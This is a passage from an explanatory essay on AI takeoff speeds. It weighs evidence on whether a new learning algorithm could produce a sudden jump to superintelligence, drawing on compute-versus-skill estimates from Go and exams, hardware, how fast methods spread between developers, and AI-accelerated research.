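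The evidence for a gap this large is indirect. The largest precedent in language models is the switch to transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate brought a gain of about 350-fold at the scale of 2023. Byrnes's best evidence is that people learn from much less data. In an early 2026 interview on the podcast *Doom Debates*, he said that language models train on tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of data. This suggests a learner could need far less data than current models do. But evolution gave people part of their advantage before birth, and a method that saves data doesn't necessarily save computation.

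### How much skill extra computing buys

A gain in efficiency matters only if it improves performance on real tasks. Greenblatt uses Go to estimate how much a tenfold increase in computing improves skill. He measures skill in standard deviations among human players, so a player two standard deviations above the average is better than about 98% of them.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's first Go program to learn entirely from self-play, had a rating of about 2400 after 15 hours of training, roughly level with the 1,000th best human. After 40 hours its rating was about 4000, somewhat above the best human. Greenblatt counts this as a rise of 1.9 standard deviations, which gives

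1.9 ÷ log10(40 ÷ 15) ≈ 4.5

standard deviations for each tenfold increase. He lowers this to between two and four, because progress within one training run can look misleadingly fast and the final version of the program was larger. At that rate, going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing.

He expects a smaller return, about 1.2 standard deviations, when AI systems reach the level of top human professionals. Redwood Research derives a similar figure partly from exam results. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than its predecessor GPT-3.5, relative to human candidates, with the equivalent of perhaps 10 to 30 times the computing. The post gives this estimate very wide error bars. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, the same climb of 5.5 standard deviations would take

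10^(5.5 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 38,000

times as much computing.

These two rates lead to different forecasts. Byrnes expects researchers to train on about ten data-centre chips. A 300-fold increase would need 3,000 chips, which many companies could rent as soon as they saw a reason to. A 38,000-fold increase would need 380,000, which only the largest developers could supply, unless better algorithms reduced the number needed. So the figures from Go are compatible with rapid improvement once the method reaches human level, even though Greenblatt uses them to argue that this improvement takes real effort.

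In Redwood Research's model, each tenfold gain for a system already at that level adds 1.2 standard deviations of skill, triples the number of copies and makes the system 1.25 times as fast. A thousandfold discovery equals three tenfold gains, so by this estimate it would add 3.6 standard deviations of skill, multiply the number of copies by 27 and roughly double the speed. Among people, 3.6 standard deviations separate an average member of a profession from the best in about 6,000.

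A change that large should be visible in research or engineering, where the best people achieve much more than average ones, but it would hardly raise scores on a test that current systems nearly always pass. Redwood Research also warns that extra skill may bring much smaller benefits beyond the human range, even in fields where it makes a large difference within that range.

### Whether partial versions would be worthless

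AI Impacts gives an economic reason to doubt that a useful technology would suddenly offer much better value for money. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons roughly fit this pattern, since they brought no clear jump in power for their cost.

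This argument works only if people know where the threshold is. Nobody will spend billions to complete a learning method that they don't recognise as promising. In the interview with Liron, Byrnes compared language models to aeroplanes and the missing method to a rocket. A new heat tile for rockets doesn't improve aeroplanes, so observers may dismiss it. Parts of a new learning method could likewise accumulate for years without improving any product.

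Unfinished general methods have usually been useful for something. The first version of Dreamer could already control simulated robots, and the intermediate brains that evolution produced helped animals survive. Greenblatt notes that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill. Another reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that the brain's algorithm might combine around 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover and useful by itself.

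Byrnes answers that early usefulness doesn't contradict him, because his two years start only when the method does something that language models cannot. As language models improve, a new method has to get further before anyone outside the field notices it. This makes a surprise more likely, but it doesn't by itself create a jump in what the best available system can do. Suppose the best language model scores 100 on some index and gains one point a month, while a new method starts at zero and gains ten points a month. The new method catches up after about 11 months. The best available score doesn't jump at that point, because the two scores are equal, but it rises ten times as fast from then on.

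An abrupt jump would require the new method to skip intermediate levels of capability. Byrnes thinks this is possible, because a single training run might start with a system too weak to be of interest and end with superintelligence. Developers who tested the system during the run would still see it improve, but everyone else would see only the finished system.

### Hardware and training time

A new method can spread quickly if it runs on chips that people already own, and because software is easy to copy, one working system could soon become millions. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software and seldom causes a discontinuity. A new audio player can reach every computer within days, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying can therefore amplify a jump, but something else has to make the first copy much better than earlier systems.

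The large data centres built for language models could make progress smoother or more abrupt, depending on when developers start using them for the new method. If developers try the method there while it is still inefficient, they will get useful but limited systems early. If they ignore it until it works well on ten chips, they could then give it thousands of times more computing power within weeks. Greenblatt, who expects gradual progress, accepts that existing data centres would allow fast scaling.

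Byrnes's estimate of training time is consistent with his estimate of computing. A current data-centre chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, so ten of them running at full speed would finish 2 × 10^22 operations in

2 × 10^22 ÷ 10^16 = 2 × 10^6 seconds

or about 23 days. But fitting 20 years of human experience into two weeks means learning about 520 times as fast as a person. Byrnes expects the speed-up to come from faster processing, from many copies learning in parallel, and from avoiding human inefficiencies. This could work for mathematics or programming, where a computer can supply the practice. It is harder for skills that depend on slow physical experiments, such as growing cells.

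A team can try a dozen or more versions in a year if each run takes a few weeks. But a run of an early, inefficient version might take a year, which would give rivals time to respond before the team finishes its second attempt.

### How long a discovery would stay with one developer

Hanson argued in 2008 that when information leaks between competitors, their results differ less because the others can copy the most successful. He thought this was the main reason success was shared more widely in farming and industry than at the origin of life, when one form of life seems to have eliminated all others.

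Past AI methods have spread within a few years or less. Stockfish's developers added a neural network about three years after AlphaZero appeared. If nostalgebraist is right about reasoning models, Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training about a year after OpenAI did. Both figures are rough, because a competitor may understand a method long before it has the staff or hardware to use it.

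Whether rivals' delay matters depends on how long the first developer takes to get from impressive results to superintelligence. If that takes two years, rivals who are six months behind will be well into the same process before the first developer finishes. If it takes one month, the first developer will finish before those rivals start.

A developer's lead also matters more when progress is faster. At Redwood Research's rate of 15-fold a year, a six-month lead is equivalent to having about four times a rival's computing power. If progress sped up to a millionfold a year, the same lead would be equivalent to having 1,000 times as much.

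If Byrnes's low estimate of the computing needed is right, the system would be easier to copy. He expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train one once the method is known, and he thinks the researchers most likely to find it are openly publishing their work on small models. A secret last step could still give one group a lead, but its rivals would already have most of the parts. Byrnes thinks a group with excellent secrecy and a clear lead could slow down for safety, but that this would realistically add months rather than years.

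### Fast progress without a jump

AI systems could transform their own field without any single large discovery. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but steep. It describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. The model predicts significantly superhuman AI within another year.

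Redwood Research's median estimate is that progress in the first year after AI fully takes over AI research would be equivalent to a millionfold increase in computing, or a doubling every 18 days if spread evenly. Redwood Research counts this as about five years of progress at the usual rate. One year of that progress would have happened anyway, so by AI Impacts' method the field would end the year about four years ahead of its old trend, which is less than half of a moderate discontinuity.

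Such a speed-up could also lead researchers to a better general learner. Byrnes doubted this in 2025, expecting language models to remain research tools comparable to software libraries. But METR tentatively attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to research help from AI systems, which suggests these systems are already more useful than that.

If AI does find a universal learning algorithm, the field will already be advancing faster than before. A thousandfold gain in efficiency equals 6.3 years of progress when efficiency rises threefold a year, but only 3.1 years if it has started to rise ninefold a year.
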